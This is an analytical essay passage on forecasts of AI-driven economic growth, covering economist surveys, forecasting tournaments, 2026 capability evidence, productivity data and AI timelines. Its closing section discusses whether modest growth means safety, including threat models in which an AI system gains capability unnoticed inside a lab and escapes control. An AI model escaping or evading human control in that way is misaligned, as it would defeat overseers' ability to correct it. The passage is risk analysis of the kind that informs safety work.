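The earlier forecast has the reverse problem. It covers growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so AI that can do years of research in days might not exist until after the forecast period. The economists' 3.3 percent is therefore almost entirely a forecast of growth before such AI is in use.

Karger and colleagues did not ask about the 15 years between the two periods, when an economic boom would be most likely. One economist explained that AI will affect growth most while firms are adopting it. If adoption finished by 2045, growth could be ordinary again in 2045–49 after a very fast decade. The 3.5 percent forecast is therefore weaker evidence against a temporary boom than against lasting explosive growth.

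A better question would have respondents forecast economic growth in each of the ten years *after* AI reaches a stated ability, whenever that happens. It would also specify how much AI keeps improving during those years. The answers would show what respondents think AI does to the economy, even if they disagree about when AI will reach that ability.

Some respondents may also not have fully imagined the rapid scenario, in which AI runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive does, and robots fix plumbing and wash dishes. One economist compared the resulting growth to that of the 1990s, when businesses adopted computers and moved online. That forecast might reflect a considered view that firms and regulators would respond slowly, or the economist might have been picturing a better version of today's software. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have kept their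 forecasts too close to the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question.

Bayesian Investor suspects that many respondents avoided making an unusual forecast by imagining that progress would stop just before it required one. He also argues that capability and adoption are hard to separate in the long run, because AI that can start and run companies does not have to wait for existing firms to change. Such companies would still need customers, permits and factories, but they would avoid much of the delay of reorganising an old business.

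He also questions who took part. About 2,200 invitations, including duplicates, went to people in the AI industry, and 30 of them completed the survey. Those who expected the greatest changes may have been too busy to spend eight hours on it. The effect could be large in such a small group, but it would not explain the economists' answers. A quarter of the AI experts did forecast growth of 10 percent a year or more for 2045–49 with rapid progress, although the group's median was 5.3 percent.

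The related survey ran in February 2026 with a different sample. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, yet both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5 percent for 2025–29. For 2045–49, the related survey's forecast was 3.0 percent, half a point higher than the main survey's. If economists are becoming more confident in AI, this has so far changed their growth forecasts little.

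### A tournament that changed few minds

Forecasters have also tried to settle the dispute by debating it. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The median superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave a 25 percent chance.

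The organisers then tried to bring the groups together. They required participants to explain their reasoning and read one another's arguments, and offered rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25 percent, but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent, widening the gap from a factor of five to a factor of ten.

The institute suspected that people with dozens of questions to answer had not studied the opposing arguments closely enough, so it ran a second study with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

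Their expectations of the inputs to AI progress do little to explain the gap. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute and Rose Hadshar compared the tournament's forecasts with the defaults in a model by Epoch AI:

| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–350% |
| Spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |

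*The post gives algorithmic progress in powers of ten, converted here to percentages.*

The superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts were much closer to each other than to Epoch AI's, and their ranges overlap on both measures. Yet the AI experts thought a year of explosive growth was five times as likely as the superforecasters did. This only weakly suggests that the two groups expected different consequences from fairly similar trends, because these inputs do not determine what AI will be able to do.

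Both groups probably underestimated the inputs to AI. Epoch AI found that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth, and spending growth of 6 to 20 percent a year could not explain the rest. A forecaster who was wrong about spending on AI may still be right about GDP, but the error is a reason to check which other forecasts depended on the spending forecast.

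### Are the arguments just weak?

The Asterisk essay attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. People start with beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI, and weak evidence should not change those beliefs much. The writer is a sceptic who took part in Asterisk's earlier debate on explosive growth, so he is almost certainly Matt Clancy. He thinks both sides are still making the arguments they made in 2023.

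Economic models illustrate his point. Jones and Tonetti's simulations produce either explosive growth or ordinary growth, depending on the assumptions. Readers who already expect one of these outcomes can accept the model and reject the assumptions that lead to the other.

A rule from probability theory shows how strong an argument would have to be:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

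The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3. To move a superforecaster from 5 to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be 19/3, or about 6.3, times more likely if explosive growth is coming than if it is not. A growth model that can produce both outcomes is much weaker evidence than that.

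However, the explanation does not fully fit the tournament. If the arguments had simply been weak, both groups should have stayed about where they were, but the superforecasters cut their odds roughly in half. The experts did not move at all, though giving the arguments the same weight would have lowered their forecast from 25 to about 14 percent. Either the two groups judged the arguments differently, or the superforecasters were influenced by one another's numbers. The essay also concedes that its explanation is partly circular, because it measures an argument's strength by whether the argument changes minds.

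Weak arguments should also leave people very uncertain, but the economists in the 2026 survey were uncertain only within limits. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave an 80 percent chance that annual growth in 2045–49 would be between 1 and 7 percent. That leaves only about a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent, even with AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical work.

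That confidence most likely comes from the historical record. Several economists noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. This is strong evidence about economies in which people do most of the work. The two sides disagree about whether it is also useful evidence about an economy in which machines do the research and much of the labour, and no such economy has existed to test this.

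## How events up to December 2026 bear on the scenarios

By December 2026, AI was doing enough research for people to check parts of each scenario, though there was no economy run by machines that could settle the argument. AI's abilities had risen faster than in a careful projection from 2025, while the economy had grown at about its usual rate. New knowledge had come quickly in mathematics but was much less visible in fields that depend on experiments.

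### Abilities against the 2025 projection

The projection to 2030 by Epoch AI is the easiest scenario to check, because it names benchmarks and dates.

| Field | Epoch AI's expectation in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks | AI solves FrontierMath in 2027 at the earliest | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier |
| Mathematical research | By 2030, AI helps turn sketches into checked proofs | AI proves the Riemann hypothesis |
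| Research engineering | AI solves day-long benchmark problems in 2027 | OpenAI's agents complete 35% of real tasks that take a person 4–8 hours |
| Weather | The remaining gains are in rare events and new data | Three-day hurricane forecasts match the two-day forecasts of earlier models |
| Medicines | Few if any drugs approved by 2030 owe anything to the AI of 2025 | A drug found with AI enters the last stage of trials |

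AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than expected. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in September, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent.

Two months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

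In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data, had expected something like it, though not so soon. They thought that if trends continued, AI would most likely have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, with people pointing it in the right direction. One of them said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and it did so in little more than one.

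Engineering looks closer to schedule, but Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 and OpenAI's 35 percent are not directly comparable. The forecast was about a benchmark with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while the 35 percent refers to whatever OpenAI's researchers happened to hand over.

### What is left of the capability-limited version

The main capability indices show no sign that AI is levelling off, so they don't support scenarios in which it does. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That rate is about 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's.

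METR found a much larger acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded in a 5 November report that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They thought AI's help with the research was the main cause. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Its comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025.

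The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check it. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". These are good reasons to doubt that the rate of progress has doubled, but they do not support the capability-limited version, which would be hard to defend even if progress had continued at the old rate.

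In "Plateau", the Centre for Future Generations' slowest scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, which did not happen. "Slow Burn" is still possible because it describes 2030, but the slowdown would have to begin soon. In "Big AI", agents speed up engineering but cannot come up with promising hypotheses, which still resembles what many researchers at OpenAI report.

A shortage of money now looks like the most likely cause of a real levelling-off. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection that building data centres and their power supply will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics says that spending at the current level would require the major AI companies to earn $2 trillion by the early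 2030s. He thinks this is very unlikely and expects construction to slow but not stop. Epoch AI's projection assumed that revenue would keep pace with investment. If it does not, growth in computing power could slow within a few years, and AI would then level off well above the level that most capability-limited scenarios describe.

AI's abilities could also level off in some fields and not in others. AI might keep proving theorems and writing programs while making little progress on work in hospitals, workshops and wet laboratories. That future would be hard to assign to either version, since AI would be limited in exactly the tasks that hold back growth.

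### AI's work on AI

The explosion argument turns on how far AI can automate AI research, and OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on this. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents finished a research task without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Takes a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

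Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that part of the overall rise may come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026).

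A 46 percent success rate is useful to someone who can check the result and try again, but it is too low for a laboratory to run without people. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and each succeeded independently, agents would complete the whole project unaided about 2 percent of the time (0.46⁵). At 90 percent per task, they would complete it 59 percent of the time. Gradual gains in reliability on single tasks could therefore cause a sudden rise in the share of whole projects that agents can complete.

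OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. The first answer implies that having the agents is equivalent to having 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times the staff, since 60 percent of the team with agents would be as productive as the whole team without them. The second implies about 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times the computing power. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that the agents have a large effect on the work and a smaller one on the pace of progress, which also depends on experiments.

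People still come up with most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

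*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment more directly. AI models designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

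This result bears on Inference Magazine's argument that running AI researchers wastes scarce chips if their ideas are only as good as the best people's. If an AI needs less than half the computing power to learn the same thing, the computing power it saves makes up for what it takes to run. But the eight tasks all had a measurable goal, and the test didn't cover deciding what is worth pursuing, which is what OpenAI's staff mostly complain about.

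TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's measures of research activity do not establish that the science itself has sped up. In September, OpenAI similarly wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it expected bottlenecks to keep overall progress from matching the growth of such measures. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

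### Fields where nature gives the answer

Outside mathematics and computing, the clearest success of 2026 was in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, up to early September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days ahead. An extra day's warning can save lives with almost no effect on GDP.

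Medicine moved at its usual speed. In September Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. Phase 3 is the last stage before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). That would be between late 2029 and late 2030, so rentosertib could become one of the few exceptions that Epoch AI allowed for. Because the drug had to pass earlier trials first, the AI that helped find it is several generations old. A drug designed by the models of December 2026 would have to go through the same stages of testing.

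Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. That is about 41 percent growth a year. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced a limit of two submissions per person a month and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Knowledge probably did not grow as fast as submissions, so the figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that AI raises the production of papers faster than it raises progress. However, a large increase in thin papers could easily hide a smaller increase in good ones.

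Mathematics suits AI because answers are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the same point about programming. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time at software projects that would take a person years or even decades, provided a computer can easily check the result and the project needs few new ideas. For a 90 percent success rate, the limit would be closer to hours or days.

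When answers are quick to check, a model can learn from millions of attempts during training and can keep trying on a new problem until something works. If a system needs one minute to write and check a step in a proof, it can make more than 500,000 attempts in a year, each building on the one before. A biologist who has to wait three weeks for cells to respond can make only 17. Running 1,000 dishes side by side gives 17,000 results a year, but still only 17 chances to learn from one round before planning the next.

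Weather forecasting shows that AI can be useful in some fields that study the physical world, as well as in theoretical ones. Forecasters cannot experiment on a hurricane, but they have decades of records for training models and can check each new prediction within days. AI should therefore spread fastest in empirical fields with large archives and quick results. Fields that study ageing, the durability of materials or the safety of a drug over ten years lack both the archives and the quick results.

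Sevilla and Edelman disagreed on the Epoch AI podcast about how far AI can speed up trial and error. One argued that companies could run a vast number of experiments at once, which might be worth six or seven rounds of ordinary trial and error. The other replied that engineers need time to build a machine, watch people use it and then build a better one. Both mechanisms exist, and their relative importance probably differs from field to field. The results of 2026 provide little evidence about which matters more, because the most dramatic ones came from work that needs no laboratory.

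### Growth, productivity and data centres

US GDP grew 2.1 percent in 2025, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve expected 2.3 percent for the year, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). Both figures are close to the 2.4 percent growth in the final year of Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, and to the rate at which the economy would probably have grown without AI.

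The third quarter's annual growth rate of 4.3 percent is less exciting than it looks, because quarterly figures vary widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Part of the latest upward revision also came from prices. Statisticians calculate real growth by dividing spending by a price index, so when they find that software prices rose less than they had thought, the same spending counts as more software. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) attributes most of the investment revision to revised software prices. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures show that the revision added 0.6 points to growth in current dollars and 0.9 points to real growth, so roughly a third of it reflects lower price estimates.

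AI's clearest effect on the economy so far is the construction of data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy with and without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which made people richer and led them to spend more, brings the effect to 0.6 percent.

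Imports explain most of the gap between 1.3 and 0.3 percent. When a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and buys three quarters of it abroad, investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $750 million, and GDP rises by the remaining $250 million. The boom also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other projects. Private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

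Furman's 0.3 percent accumulated over a little more than two years, so data centres added about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth. CBS News reports that Capital Economics estimates AI investment added about 0.3 points in 2025 and expects it to add the same in 2026. Even the higher figure is small compared with the swings in quarterly growth.

None of this is evidence that AI makes anyone more productive, because construction counts towards GDP even if the chips later stand idle. If the chips prove useful, the benefit shows up afterwards, as firms produce more with the same workers and equipment. Furman left this effect out of the simulation. He thinks it is just beginning, with signs that are visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large".

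Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is the natural place to look for an effect of AI on the economy. In the US it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, but it grew no faster in the year when AI proved famous theorems than in the years around it. The later revision of GDP will probably add 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to the yearly figure, which would not change this comparison much.

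Timing also counts against AI as the cause of the improvement. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, partly because it already appears to speed up research. They did most of their analysis in June, before the autumn's results.

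Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, The Tribune reports. This fits the explosion models better, since the share would fall if machines were replacing workers. But it also falls when profits rise faster than wages for other reasons, as they can in a boom.

The growth-limited version predicts this combination of rapidly rising AI ability and ordinary economic growth. It also fits *AI 2027*, in which the wider economy changes late. The record refutes the view that AI good enough for research would promptly show up in GDP. It is too early to tell whether the gap between ability and growth will last or is only a short delay.

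A collapse in AI investment would not show which scenario is right either. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein said the boom was probably a bubble but still expected AI to raise productivity significantly. Furman pointed out that customers can easily switch from one company's model to another's. Such competition could leave investors with losses while the firms that use AI keep the benefit.

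### How forecasters moved

The METR report changed more minds than any economic statistic did. The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecast dates earlier all year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

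In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance that one would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

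They start from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone has sped progress up 1.7 times, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. That would put actual progress five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Extending recent trends in several ways then gives dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

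The result is sensitive to the starting figure. If progress had sped up only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation would give 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2, about the speed-up the group assumes for May 2026. The different methods are also not fully independent, because much of the data comes from Anthropic. And before the report, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance under the group's most aggressive model. Such a surprise is a reason to revise the model, as Lifland and colleagues did, but also some reason to doubt the measurement.

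The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The mathematical results were a major reason for the change. They support his forecast for AI research better than his forecast for every field, because many AI experiments give a clear answer within hours or days.

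Others changed their views less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil therefore expects powerful AI later than Moll and Imas, who think abilities are already exploding, but he expects it to raise GDP much more than they do.

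### Two timelines, not one

None of the November updates was a forecast of GDP. One company can create an automated researcher by building a system that does one kind of job, but 10 percent growth requires millions of firms and households together to produce a tenth more than they did a year earlier. Such growth depends on the automated researcher, but also on how quickly people put AI to work and what physical work robots can do.

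The Epoch AI podcast keeps these dates apart. In the future that Sevilla and Edelman considered most likely:

- **By 2030**, US growth has risen from 2 to about 4 percent a year, helped by spending on chips and data centres.
- **In 2034 or 2035**, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and growth reaches about 10 percent.
- **Around 2038**, after a three-year build-up, robots do a large share of physical work.
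- **By 2040**, their forecasting method breaks down because events move too fast.

They stop at 10 percent in 2035 because Epoch AI estimates that Americans spend only about 30 percent of their working time on tasks that someone could do remotely. In the earlier weak-link example, with σ at 0.5, making that share of tasks free doubled output if displaced workers moved to other tasks. What that does to annual growth depends on how long the change takes:

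| Years for AI to take over remote work | Annual growth if workers move | Annual growth if they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 4.5% | 3.2% |

*Includes ordinary growth of 2 percent a year from other sources.*

This table does not include the date on which AI becomes able to do the work. If that date moves from 2035 to 2028, the years of faster growth may start sooner, but growth during them is no higher unless adoption also speeds up. An earlier date should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of peak growth only if the forecaster thinks that more capable AI will also shorten the time it takes to adopt AI or to build robots. The AI Futures Project believes this, and Moll and Imas mostly do not.

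Robot deployment follows a different timetable from AI progress. Sevilla and Edelman thought companies could not yet make a robot as good as a person for $100,000. Even at that price, a million robots would cost $100 billion, and a hundred million would cost $10 trillion, about as much as Brookings projected for the whole AI build-out to 2032. Better AI could lower the price, but companies would still have to build the factories.

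One of the pair was uneasy about their own scenario because it seemed "bizarre" that so much research would have so little effect on anything. This is a fair objection to the growth-limited version in general. Defenders of that version can answer that bottlenecks limit the effect, but they have to say which bottlenecks and for how long.

Their dates also reflected the mode, the single most likely course of events. One of the writers put the median perhaps a decade later because more things could slow AI down than speed it up. Progress in mathematics has since been much faster than in the scenario. The growth forecast can't be checked yet, because its first real test is whether the growth rate reaches 4 percent by 2030.

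### What to watch for by 2028–2030

Sevilla and Edelman wanted to record their expectations in advance because they thought AI would look astonishing in two years even if progress was slow, and that people would then be tempted to conclude it was fast. Similarly, it would be remarkable if AI proved another famous theorem in 2027, but all the remaining scenarios allow for that. The observations below would distinguish them better, though the thresholds are rough and each should hold for two or three years before anyone relies on it.

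| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Yearly gains on capability indices fall to half their 2026 rate, even for unreleased models | Capability-limited version |
| AI supplies most core ideas at a leading company, but progress runs at only two or three times its old pace | Growth-limited version, with experiments and chips as the bottleneck in AI research |
| AI supplies most core ideas, and progress runs at ten times its old pace | Intelligence explosion |
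| People use AI in a quarter of their working hours, but productivity still grows about 2% a year | Growth-limited version, because of weak links |
| AI can do most office work, but people use it in under a tenth of their working hours | Growth-limited version, because of slow adoption |
| Productivity grows more than 4% a year without a recession to recover from | Growth well above the historical range |
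| Factories make hundreds of thousands of capable general-purpose robots a year | Much faster growth in the 2030s |

The share of work hours spent using AI deserves more attention than it gets, because it helps show whether slow adoption explains slow growth, which GDP alone can't show. If that share rises from 5.7 percent in August 2025 to more than 25 percent and productivity barely moves, slow adoption can no longer be the main reason. Either something else is holding output back, or AI saves much less time than its users think.

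In laboratory science, the length of projects would be better evidence than the number of papers of whether AI is easing the bottleneck. If it is, the time from choosing a drug target to the first trial in people should fall, and so should the number of experiments that people must do by hand. A successful trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs, could not show that AI improves the odds for drugs in general, because it is only one drug.

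Growth of 4 percent in 2030 would be consistent with two different views. Sevilla and Edelman expect it as a step on the way to 10 percent, while Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable level for the whole period. Whether growth kept rising in the following years would decide between them.

The most informative outcome would be an early automated researcher followed by ordinary economic growth. Suppose one appears in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, and the United States is still growing at 2 or 3 percent in 2030. That would refute the capability-limited version. The growth-limited version would have passed its first hard test, because AI would have had three years to improve itself and speed up its own adoption. If no such researcher has appeared by 2030, ordinary growth would not yet count as a test of the growth-limited version.

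A slump could make AI's effect on growth harder to see. Furman estimates that an end to the data-centre boom and the loss of the related gains in share prices would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Growth of 1.8 percent in 2028 might then hide a real gain from AI. Growth in 2026 is also an imperfect measure of AI's effect, because part of it came from construction. Productivity over several years is therefore a better guide than GDP in any single year.

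## Whether modest growth would mean safety

Ordinary growth would make some AI disasters less likely, but it would not rule them out. "Safe" can mean at least three things:

- No AI system takes control away from people.
- Nobody uses AI to kill a large share of humanity or destroy civilisation.
- AI does not cause severe and lasting social harm, such as mass unemployment or rule by a handful of companies.

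Modest growth is the strongest evidence against an AI takeover when AI's abilities have levelled off, because a system that cannot carry out a long project cannot take over a country. If abilities keep rising while growth stays modest, any protection has to come from people handing work over to AI slowly. In both scenarios, modest growth is weak evidence about the risk of deliberate misuse. It is some evidence against mass unemployment, but very little against other social harms.

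### Why slow change could be safer

Slow change gives people time to correct faults. Suppose engineers need two years to find and fix a dangerous fault in AI agents. By the time the fix is ready, four times as many agents will have the fault if the number of agents doubles every year, and 256 times as many if it doubles every three months.

Sytsma cites a 2024 study in which Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar argument. They found that when a technology might cause a disaster, adopting it gradually can be best, because society learns about the risks along the way. This works only if the danger first appears in small failures. People would learn much less from watching a system that behaved well until it was too powerful to correct.

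AI used as a tool, as in Tool World, also has less independent power, since a person decides what to do with each result. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that controllable tools could bring great advances in health care without the dangers of more general systems. But the independent researcher Gwern argues that agents work better than tools. If Gwern is right, companies will always be tempted to turn their tools into agents, and keeping AI a tool will require rules that become harder to maintain as agents improve.

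The closest theoretical link between modest growth and human control comes from Charles Jones's 2024 work on the "AI dilemma", as Sytsma summarises it. If AI progress depends on human labour, growth stays limited and manageable. If AI can in effect multiply its own research effort, explosive growth and loss of control both become real possibilities. The bottleneck that protects people here is human work in *AI research*. A shortage of nurses and electricians could also hold back GDP, but it would not slow a laboratory that no longer needed human researchers.

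Institutions can adapt too. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK of a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a bill that would extend cybersecurity rules to new sectors and a five-year programme to build automated national defences. In a pilot project, the centre used leading AI models to search government code and found hundreds of potential weaknesses. Better AI helps defenders as well as attackers, though a five-year programme is slow compared with the attacks described below.

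### Growth is a late indicator of danger

The economist Eli Dourado doubts that AI will speed up growth much, because regulation and other obstacles hold back large industries such as housing and health care. In an online discussion of his argument, one reader accepted it as a reason to doubt explosive growth, but concluded that AI was no less likely to become dangerous, only less likely to disrupt the economy first. The reader argued that AI could become more and more intelligent inside a laboratory while regulation limited its effect on the economy, and that people would then underestimate it until it escaped.

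A dangerous AI system could plausibly emerge without a visible rise in economic growth, because even a large company is a small part of the economy. A company that adds $30 billion of value a year accounts for 0.1 percent of a $30 trillion economy. If it doubled its output in a year, growth would rise by 0.1 percentage points, which no one would notice in figures that statisticians sometimes revise by almost a full point. A system that the company kept for its own research might not raise its sales at all. The decisive events in *AI 2027* involve systems used internally in this way.

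Slow adoption offers some protection, because a hostile AI system would have fewer robots and factories to take over. But it also means fewer outsiders see what the best systems can do. Tests of unreleased models and records of their misbehaviour would give earlier warning of danger than GDP figures.

### When faster science creates the danger

Research that helps people cure diseases can also help them create new ones. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimated whether faster science is worth this risk. He compared the world as it is with one that stops doing science for a year. The second world loses a year of discoveries, but it also enters the "time of perils" a year later. This is his name for a period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

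In the simplest version of the argument, a parent thinks about a child, born just as the dangerous period begins, and a future grandchild. Let *d* be the extra chance of dying each year during that period. An additional year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. In return, the grandchild gains 0.125 percent in lifetime wellbeing from higher income and 0.261 percent from longer life. Science is worth the risk if

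2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%

which means that *d* must be below about 0.19 percent a year.

The full model adds delays. Clancy assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus could spread everywhere within weeks or months. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to remain a guide. He took his estimates of the danger from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

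| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Level at which science stops being worthwhile | 0.13–0.15% | 0.13–0.15% |
| Chance of human extinction, per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future at which extinction risk outweighs the benefits | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–470 years |

*The last row counts in years of the present wellbeing of everyone alive. Its ranges, and those in the second row, reflect two ways of modelling health and population.*

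For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1 percent of the world's population in 2021. The experts' figure is therefore equivalent to an additional death toll of that size every two and a half years, and the superforecasters' figure to one every 48 years.

If extinction is left out, the benefits of science easily outweigh its risks, since even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even level. In Clancy's preferred version, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With the experts' forecasts, it does 48 times as much.

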